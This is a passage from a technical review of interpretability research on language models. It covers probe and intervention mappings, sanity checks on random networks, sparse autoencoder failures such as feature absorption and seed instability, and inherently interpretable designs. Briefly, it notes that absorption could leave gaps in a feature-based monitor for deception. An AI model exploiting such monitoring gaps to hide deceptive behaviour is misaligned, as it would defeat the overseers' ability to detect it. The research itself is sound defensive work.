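A second reply is to require the mapping to work on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping in the theorem is an extreme case of overfitting. When they used different names for training and testing in the indirect object task, interchange accuracy was low.

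This requirement assumes that the model represents a variable in the same way across the inputs tested. Even a real mechanism may violate this assumption, as with the directions in BERT that carried a concept in only one corpus. The requirement also doesn't exclude every bad mapping. The mapping that scored over 80% on a small random network was tested on inputs outside its training set, and the layer 8 direction in GPT-2 small worked on new names and a new sentence template. So failure on new inputs is good evidence against a mapping, but success is only moderate evidence for it.

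The third reply is to penalise complexity. Voita and Titov had proposed this for probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects the effort of learning the probe as well as its final accuracy, so random labels take many bits to send even if a large probe can eventually fit them.

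The complexity of the mapping was informative in Pythia too. Early in training, only large mappings matched the algorithm, but by the end one- and two-layer mappings were enough. Anyone who penalises complexity assumes that models keep the variables they use in a form that is simple to read. This is plausible, since later layers have to use them, but "simple" depends on which operations count as basic, and nobody has a principled rule for how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex mapping. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear mappings where there is independent reason to expect linear representations.

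### Tests on untrained networks

The test with untrained Pythia models is of a kind that researchers first used on explanations of image classifiers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that highlight the pixels most relevant to a classifier's decision in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the highlighted images. If the highlighting hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the classifier has learned.

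Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same images regardless of the model's weights. Their output resembled that of an edge detector, which uses no classifier. Plain gradients changed with the weights, as they should. The researchers also found that looking at the images was not enough to tell how much the values had changed. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, although the rank correlation between the new and original values, with signs included, had fallen to zero almost at once.

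In a second test, they trained classifiers on randomly shuffled labels until the classifiers had memorised more than 95% of the labels. If an explanation looks the same for one of these classifiers as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't describe the relationship between images and their correct labels.

The same reasoning applies to probes, learned directions and sparse autoencoders. If a method works as well on a random network as on a trained one, its success may come from its own capacity or the structure of its inputs, rather than anything the network learned. This is why it mattered that DAS found a working direction in an MLP with random weights.

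But the result of the test depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on them. If an image contains only one object, a good explanation of a trained classifier may highlight much the same pixels as an explanation of a random network, so similar explanations don't prove that the method ignores the weights.

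Random networks also preserve much of the information in their inputs. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work in which untrained networks provided useful representations for classifying images, and the theorem about random transformers implies that their activations still identify the input. A probe that succeeds on an untrained network may therefore be reading information that the activations do contain. Its success undermines only the claim that training put the information there, and a fair test of that claim is to measure how much better the probe does on the trained network.

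An intervention that succeeds on an untrained network is harder to defend this way. The activations of an untrained Pythia model may well encode the order of the names, but the model has no procedure for choosing a name from that order. If a mapping makes the model's outputs match the algorithm's, the procedure must come largely from the mapping.

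## Do sparse autoencoder features reflect the model's own units?

A sparse autoencoder also maps activations to something people can read, but researchers don't specify in advance which concepts it should find. Its dictionary usually has many more entries, or features, than the activation has dimensions, because a model could use superposition to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. A feature may or may not match a concept the model represents.

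### The objective

For an activation *h*, an encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard loss, which adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error:

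loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only the *k* most active features for each input and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4), the b terms are zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activating the first two features at 3 and 4 reconstructs the activation exactly, and so does activating the third at 5. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first reconstruction and 0.5 for the second. Activating the third feature at 4.95 lowers the loss further, to 0.4975, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises.

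If the model represents one concept along (0.6, 0.8), a single feature in that direction is the right description. But the model might represent "red" along the first axis and "triangle" along the second, and the text might be about a red triangle. The loss would still be lower with the single feature, which merges the two concepts. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) call this problem feature composition in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

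### Why sparsity stands in for interpretability

Nobody has a list of a model's concepts to train a sparse autoencoder against, so researchers use sparsity as a proxy they can compute. This is reasonable if the superposition hypothesis is right, because a short, accurate description of an activation should then consist of the few concepts present. A short list of active features is also easier to read than thousands of numbers.

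But the sparsity penalty favours short descriptions whether or not their parts match the model's own units. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme example of a dictionary of unlimited size, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature each time but would be a lookup table that explains nothing.

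A larger dictionary may split a feature for punctuation marks into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. The general feature then disappears, even if punctuation is the concept the model uses. Dictionaries of any size can also fail to separate concepts that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate such concepts without further assumptions.

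### A feature for S that misses "short"

A feature can also keep its general meaning but fail on some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this failure "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. They studied it in Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries published by Google DeepMind. Their prompts gave examples of words with their first letters and ended with an unfinished line such as "dog has the first letter:". They also trained a linear probe for each letter, as a reference for which words' activations encode it as the first letter.

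In one layer 3 dictionary of about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". It classifies such words with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't activate on "short", although a probe detects the S there and the model can spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

Chanin and colleagues then checked whether feature 1085 was carrying the information about the letter:

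1. They compared its direction with the probe's. The cosine similarity was only 0.12, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510. But feature 1085 was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.
2. They set feature 1085 to zero on "short". The model's score for S, relative to its average score for the other letters, fell by more than 6. No other feature had an effect near that size.
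3. They removed the S direction from feature 1085 and set it to zero again. This time there was no significant effect, so the S component had been responsible.

The model therefore seems to use much the same S direction for "short" as for other words, and the exception exists only in the dictionary. A list of feature 6510's strongest examples would not reveal the gap, because those words all start with S. A researcher has to check S words on which the feature is inactive. Chanin and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and warn that it matters most where a feature has to detect every case, as in a monitor for deception.

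### Why the loss rewards absorption

Let *f₁* be the direction for "starts with S" and *f₂* the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles to each other. The activation for "short" is *f₁* + *f₂*, and for any other S word it is *f₁*. Without absorption, the dictionary has one feature for each direction, and both features have the value 1 on "short".

Now let δ, between 0 and 1, be the degree of absorption. The "short" feature's direction becomes f₂ + δf₁, and the encoder lowers the S feature's activation on "short" to 1 − δ. The reconstruction is still exact:

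(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

But the two activations now add up to 2 − δ. If "short" has probability *p* and all other S words together have probability *q*, the average sum of the activations is:

p(2 − δ) + q

This sum falls steadily as δ rises, so the loss is lowest at full absorption, where the S feature does not activate on "short". With p = 0.05 and q = 0.20, the sum falls by a sixth, from 0.30 to 0.25, without reducing accuracy.

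The proof allows the "short" feature's direction to grow longer than one, which makes the sparsity penalty on its activation too small. Many autoencoders fix the length at one. The feature would then need an activation of about 1.41 at full absorption, and the average would be 0.27. Absorption would still reduce the penalty, but by less.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training small autoencoders on artificial data with four known directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but produced the pattern above when one occurred only together with another. Absorption was partial when the more specific direction occurred alone 5% of the time. The general feature's activation was then 0.67 when both directions were present, compared with 1 when only the general direction was present.

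Removing the sparsity penalty doesn't solve the problem. In a design that instead limits the number of active features, absorption lets the autoencoder activate one fewer feature, so it can use another to reconstruct something else. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a design of this kind too.

A heavy penalty can also make the dictionary lose specific concepts. Suppose that *k* kinds of fruit are present, each adding a component of length α to a shared "fruit" direction. Describing only the shared direction uses *k* − 1 fewer active features but leaves an error of α²k. *HiPACE* (2026) derives the penalty per active feature at which the reduction in total penalty equals this error, λ = α²k/(k − 1). With three fruits and α = 0.5, any λ above 0.375 makes the loss lower when the dictionary represents only "fruit" and drops the apple, the banana and the pear.

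### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues counted a case of absorption when all the main features for a letter were inactive on a word, the probe still detected the letter, and a single other feature had a dominant effect on the model's answer. They calculated the absorption rate by dividing the number of cases by the number of words the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. The rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries, and it varied widely between letters.

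*C²R* (2026) reports absorption rates below 10% for Q, J and X in Gemma-2-2B, similar to or lower than the rates for C and S. But its autoencoder was trained with a term designed to reduce absorption, so these figures probably understate the rate in ordinary autoencoders. Chanin and colleagues' count is also conservative, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases in which several features share the letter. Their method can't measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the last token. First letters are also unusually convenient to test, and the absorption rates for concepts like deception are unknown.

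### Autoencoders on random transformers

In absorption, a feature only partly matches a concept the model has learned. A more basic worry is that an autoencoder might produce readable features from a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions that had random weights, some of which kept the trained token vectors while others had random ones. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so the same token had a different vector every time it appeared.

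For each autoencoder, a language model explained 100 features and was scored on how well it could use those explanations to judge where the features were active. In the larger models, these scores were similar for trained and random transformers, while the control was close to chance. Explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder reproduces, was also similar. The explanation scores distinguished trained from random transformers somewhat better in the smallest models, and earlier work had found clear differences in one-layer transformers and in models trained on chess.

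Heap and colleagues got better results with a simpler measure, how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features become more abstract, but stayed low in random models. For instance, the examples that most strongly activated one feature in layer 12 of a random Pythia-6.9B all contained "small". Only the trained models had many features that were active on a variety of tokens and still had accurate explanations.

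The feature for "small" may describe the activations correctly, but a good explanation score for such a feature is not evidence of anything the model learned. The same is true of a probe that succeeds on an untrained network. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may capture more in trained models than in random ones, and their measure of spread suggests that autoencoders do.

### Dictionaries with random parts

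In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They first tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the autoencoders exactly 3,200 features and the correct level of sparsity.

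When some directions were much more common than others, as some concepts are in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common directions in each case. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features over many inputs, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are right.

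It is unclear how well these percentages transfer to real models. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, but only 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, so the artificial directions interfere with one another more. But the artificial directions also occurred independently of one another. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the correlations in real data would make recovery harder, and absorption is one reason to think they are right.

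They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three baselines:

- A *frozen decoder* has random feature directions that never change, so training can only adjust when each feature is active.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* also starts with random directions, but training can move each one as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or above.
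- A *frozen encoder* fixes at random what each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the directions.

These baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on the usual measures:

| Measure | Baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
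| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The result is less damaging than the word "random" suggests, because the decoder that explained 79% of the variance was only soft-frozen, and its directions could still change substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that point, about thirty times the overlap expected by chance. Learning the directions does improve the dictionary. The fully frozen decoder explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained version.

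The measure that uses a single feature to detect a concept is the weakest. In one comparison, an autoencoder with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. With 73,728 features available, some will match almost any concept by chance. The editing test also selects features, using a trained mask to determine which ones to copy from one city to another. Training the mask can produce a useful combination even from a random dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on autoencoders themselves.

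### Different seeds, different features

If a dictionary listed the model's own units, training it again should produce the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. They paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximise total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

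By this standard, two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two of about 33,000 for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had poor explanations, but some had very good ones. One feature, whose explanation scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder might have missed the first feature.

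Agreement between autoencoders fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the standard penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement. But in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, TopK recovered the largest number of true directions. Both results can be true, because a real model's activations may not have a single correct set of directions as the artificial data did.

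In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the unshared features. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

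Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The comparison used more unstable features because they are active less often. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments.

The individual unstable features changed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same subspace each time. This can happen when activations are spread across a plane with no preferred pair of axes. Each autoencoder still learns particular axes, which depend on its random seed. In that case, the plane is a better candidate for the model's unit than any single feature in it.

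Stability across seeds doesn't prove that a feature is one of the model's units either. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so a "starts with S" feature that fails to fire on "short" could reappear in every run.

### Can features control behaviour?

The best evidence that some features matter to the model comes from interventions. In the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues set the feature for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the feature for another letter to its usual level. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, this often made the model give the new letter, though the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Unlike in the editing test with the trained mask, they chose the features by their similarity to a probe and not by their effect on the answer, so the success is harder to attribute to selection.

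Other tests that sound causal do not measure the language model's behaviour. In one *SAEBench* test, a classifier has learned to rely on a person's gender when it should identify their profession. Researchers set the features most linked to gender to zero and check whether the classifier gets better at identifying professions. This tests whether a few features isolate gender, but the classifier is separate from the language model. Karvonen and colleagues also found that simpler methods outperform autoencoders on several of their tasks.

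Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features, each in many contexts, and recorded how the model's output scores changed. Few features had a consistent effect along one direction. Features for fixed information, such as a fact about a place, more often had structured effects, though usually along several directions. Features linked to operations that depend on context mostly had diffuse effects.

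A feature can be one of the model's own units even if changing it has inconsistent effects. In the indirect object task, for example, a single signal to avoid the second name favours Mary in one sentence and John in another. But inconsistent effects do make even a clear label a poor guide to what changing the feature will do.

### Designs that reduce absorption

Some of the problems come from the objective, so changing it can reduce them. Bussmann and colleagues developed Matryoshka autoencoders, which divide the features into groups. The first group has to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first and second groups together, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss sums the errors from all these reconstructions. If an S feature in the first group didn't activate on "short", the first reconstruction would lack the S information, because the "short" feature belongs to a later group.

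On artificial data with known general and specific directions, a Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the structure, while an ordinary autoencoder showed absorption. Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 autoencoders of seven designs, and the Matryoshka design did best on absorption and on several other measures of how well features separate concepts. It was slightly worse at reconstruction, so a researcher who ranked the designs by reconstruction would not have chosen it.

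*Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that Matryoshka autoencoders reduce some absorption but increase hedging, in which a dictionary that is too small mixes correlated concepts together. Adjusting the weights of the different dictionary sizes gives a better balance, but both problems remain. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reduced absorption in both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B by disrupting the patterns in which words occur together during training.

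### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. This seems the best reading of the evidence in late 2026. Trained dictionaries capture more than random ones, and some of their features can change a model's answers in predictable ways. But the standard scores can't show that any particular feature is one of the model's units, and the usual training objective rewards distorting general concepts.

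Researchers are getting better at identifying which features to trust. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across runs, and after brief tuning these explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that statistics from a single TopK run can predict which features are stable, without training many dictionaries. The best predictor was how close a feature is to others in the dictionary, and those in crowded regions were more likely to be stable.

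The lack of uniqueness matters more for some uses than for others. Someone looking for an unexpected influence on a model's answer can take a candidate feature from any dictionary and test it on the model. Early on, researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and so establish, for example, that it would never lie. That would require a complete dictionary, but about a third of the features in each of Paulo and Belrose's nine Pythia dictionaries were missing from all the others.

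## Does training a model to be interpretable reveal its mechanism?

A sparse autoencoder describes a model that has already been trained. Developers can instead change the model itself so that its own neurons, weights or concepts are easier to interpret. This could make the explanation match the mechanism, because the interpretable parts would also be the parts that do the computing. But training may also move the computation that is hard to interpret into parts of the model that researchers don't examine.

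### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons less polysemantic by replacing the non-linear function in the MLP layers. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's value by a share that depends on all the other values in the layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Large values therefore suppress small ones. In a layer of four neurons, a feature that activates one neuron at 4 keeps almost all of its value, but a feature that activates every neuron at 1 shrinks to a quarter. This favours storing each feature on its own neuron.

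Some of the researchers then judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each, looking at about 20 excerpts that strongly activated it. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In a model with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

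With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers restored the lost performance by following SoLU with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. They now think this worked partly because it let the model use features spread across many neurons again.

The table shows an example with four neurons and omits the normalisation's learned constants. One feature puts 4 on the third neuron, and another puts 1 on each of the first two.

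| Features present | Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron feature | (0, 0, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 3.79, 0) | (−0.58, −0.58, 1.73, −0.58) |
| Spread-out feature | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Both | (1, 1, 4, 0) | (0.04, 0.04, 3.58, 0) | (−0.57, −0.57, 1.73, −0.60) |

The researchers inspected the values after SoLU but before normalisation, where the spread-out feature reaches only 0.37, about a tenth of the single-neuron feature's value. Anyone who reads only a neuron's strongest examples would probably miss it. But the model's next matrix receives the normalised values, in which the spread-out feature is back at full size. This feature nearly vanishes when the single-neuron feature is also present, so the model can use it mainly on inputs where no single neuron dominates.

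Normalisation also cancels any factor that all the neurons share, including the sum in SoLU's denominator. A model without that denominator would give the same outputs, but the activations that researchers inspect would differ. Some of the gain in readability may therefore come from a rescaling that doesn't affect the model's outputs.

The direct evidence for hidden features is informal. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The sorting wasn't blinded, but Elhage and colleagues thought the effect was too striking to be an accident. They still consider SoLU an improvement because it helped them understand early layers where they had previously made almost no progress.

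The researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure because it covers only strong activations. They considered this a bigger problem when training optimises for those activations to be readable.

### Sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) constrained the weights instead. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training progressed, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

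The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. To find the circuit for a task, they trained a mask that keeps or deletes each *node*. A node is a neuron, one coordinate inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one residual coordinate. Deleting a node means fixing it at its average value over the training text. They trained the mask to minimise both the task error and the number of nodes kept, and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a cross-entropy of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

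These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing quote the model predicts.

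Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average falls as the list gets longer, which suggests that the model will close long nested lists incorrectly. The complete sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment also made the sparse model close a flat list twice. These errors are good evidence for the explanation, because it predicted them on inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

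Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful. Their test replaces each deleted node with its average value. A stricter test would use values the node has on other text, and in early experiments this was much harder to pass.

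### A small circuit for a nonsense task

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable, but Drori found several differences between these circuits and the complete models.

One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but pruning still found a circuit for it, even though the complete model has no reason to contain a mechanism for that task.

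Pruned circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the complete model. In the complete model, one attention head attended mainly to the person's name when the model predicted the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the words, and the circuit worked only because it had kept nodes that were nearly inactive on everything except names. Another node was positive on male names in the complete model but negative on female names after pruning.

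The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In all the sentences used for pruning, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second person's. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs met the target. Many of the 77 resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both people had the same gender. The complete model gave the right pronoun 81% probability on average in these cases, so it can't have been using the opposite-gender rule.

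Normalisation is also part of the explanation here. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 towards the right answer, and the final residual vector has length 10. Normalisation divides by this length, giving 2/10 = 0.2. If pruning keeps only two of those nodes but shrinks the vector to length 1, the result is still 0.2/1 = 0.2. The circuit therefore appears to match the complete model with a tenth of the nodes. When Drori fixed the divisors at their values from the complete model, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better in a model with a residual width of 3,072, but worse in one with a width of 1,024, so normalisation does not fully explain the problem.

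Drori deleted nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zeros gave smaller circuits in Drori's models, though one commenter on the post had generally found the opposite. Drori concedes that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but they would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun.

Another reply reports similar problems in work that splits a model's weights into simpler components. If a researcher can choose many nodes to delete at once, some choice will usually make the remaining errors cancel out, so the output is still correct. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to delete. A circuit then passes only if it works whichever of those nodes are deleted.

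As Drori says, these results count against the pruning method, not against sparse training. They also don't undermine the bracket circuit much, because its predictions held in the complete model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether individual weights have an explanation, without pruning for a single task. It uses Gao and colleagues' model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had an explanation, far more than in the dense ones. The weights are tested on the full range of training text because a component can do different things on different kinds of input, as *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* explains.

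### Training with named concepts

The AI developer Guide Labs took a third approach and trained a model on a list of human concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and learns by filling in masked tokens. To build the list, the developers used language models to tag millions of documents and grouped the tags into about 33,700 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus with these concepts.

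Steerling has an extra module between its last transformer layer and its output. The module splits the final vector *h* into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The named part *k* is a sum of learned directions, one for each concept on the list, each weighted by how strongly the module detects its concept. The unnamed part *u* is a similar sum over a much larger set of unlabelled directions, and ε is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, each part's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly.

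But this equation holds by definition, because ε is the difference between *h* and the other two parts, so it would be just as exact if the named directions were random. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the decomposition would then be "practically vacuous", so they add several terms to the usual token-prediction loss. One rewards the module for detecting the labelled concepts, another trains *u* to reproduce whatever they leave out of *h*, and a third discourages correlation between *k* and *u*. The researchers also randomly drop ε during training so that the model relies on it less.

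The developers report four measures of interpretability, all of which improve with more training compute. Two are loss terms calculated on new text, and a third, "concept contribution", is closely related to the term that trains *u*. Improvement in these three shows that the model learned the constraints and that they carry over to new text, but one would also expect it from more training.

Concept contribution is the measure most relevant to the mechanism. It adds up the absolute contributions of *k* and *u* to a token's score and divides by the total for all three parts. Steerling scores 0.876. Because the measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, this score doesn't show that human concepts explain most of each prediction. If *k* contributed 1, *u* contributed 6 and ε contributed 1, the score would be 7/8, or 0.875, even though the named concepts supplied only an eighth of the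 total. A high score is especially easy to reach this way because training pushes *u* to capture everything the named concepts miss. Showing that the named concepts account for the prediction would require reporting their share separately, or removing *u* and ε and measuring how well the model still predicts.

Even if named concepts account for a large share of the output, that share could be misleading. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept whose activation also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the output would be calculated correctly, but the label would describe only part of what it does. To limit this leakage, they often replace the model's concept activations with the correct labels during training, especially early on.

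The fourth measure is more independent, since no loss term targets it directly. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that a concept's direction promotes most match the concept's name, and Steerling averages 3.77. This is reasonable evidence that the directions mean roughly what their labels suggest. The developers also ran a blind study in which people rated the automatic labels above human-written ones, by 3.98 to 3.50 on a five-point scale. But those raters judged lists of words from the training text, so the study supports the concept list and not Steerling's use of it.

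The module also covers only the last step. The transformer layers before it can compute *h* in any way, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to explain every neuron or attention head. They report that the constraints do little harm to performance: Steerling scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

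### What independent measure remains?

Once researchers optimise a measure of interpretability, a good score on it mainly shows that the optimisation worked. For example, Drori switched early in a project to setting nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits at the same accuracy, and only later suspected that the change had made the circuits less faithful.

Researchers can independently check an explanation by using a network whose mechanism they already know. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* does this for a tool that replaces a model's MLP layers with sparse features, each of which can write to several later layers. In a small logical network, the tool could represent a computation with several successive steps as a sum of single steps. The outputs still matched, but the explanation left out the intermediate steps.

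Nobody knows the true circuit of a real language model, so independent evidence has to come from the model's behaviour on inputs not used in the optimisation. The bracket explanation passed such a test, but many of Drori's pronoun circuits failed one. A researcher found SoLU's hidden features by looking at weak activations, which the original measure had left out.

### The case for building it in

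Some design constraints hold exactly, whatever the training objective rewards. If a weight is zero, no signal passes through that connection, so any hidden pathway must use the remaining connections. The four main components of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. A researcher can examine the other 32 one at a time. By comparison, a single MLP neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536 connections. The advantage shrinks for harder tasks, and the six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections.

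Steerling's concept directions are part of the model, so researchers don't have to search for them afterwards and risk finding a different set each time. Masked tokens also appear throughout Steerling's training, so masking a word to measure its influence doesn't put the model into an unfamiliar state, the way patching can.

These advantages apply only to models built this way. To learn about an ordinary model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type signal from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment on where a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. As with a steering vector, controlling the dense model this way doesn't establish that it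 normally closes quotes as the sparse model does.

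## Which checks detect an illusion, and what does each miss?

An intervention can succeed through a route the model doesn't normally use, so researchers need other evidence that a direction is faithful. Makelov and colleagues collected such evidence for a second direction in GPT-2 small. They trained both directions with DAS to carry the position signal in the indirect object task. The first was in the layer 8 MLP, and the second was in the residual stream at the last word, just after layer 8.

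### One direction, checked in full

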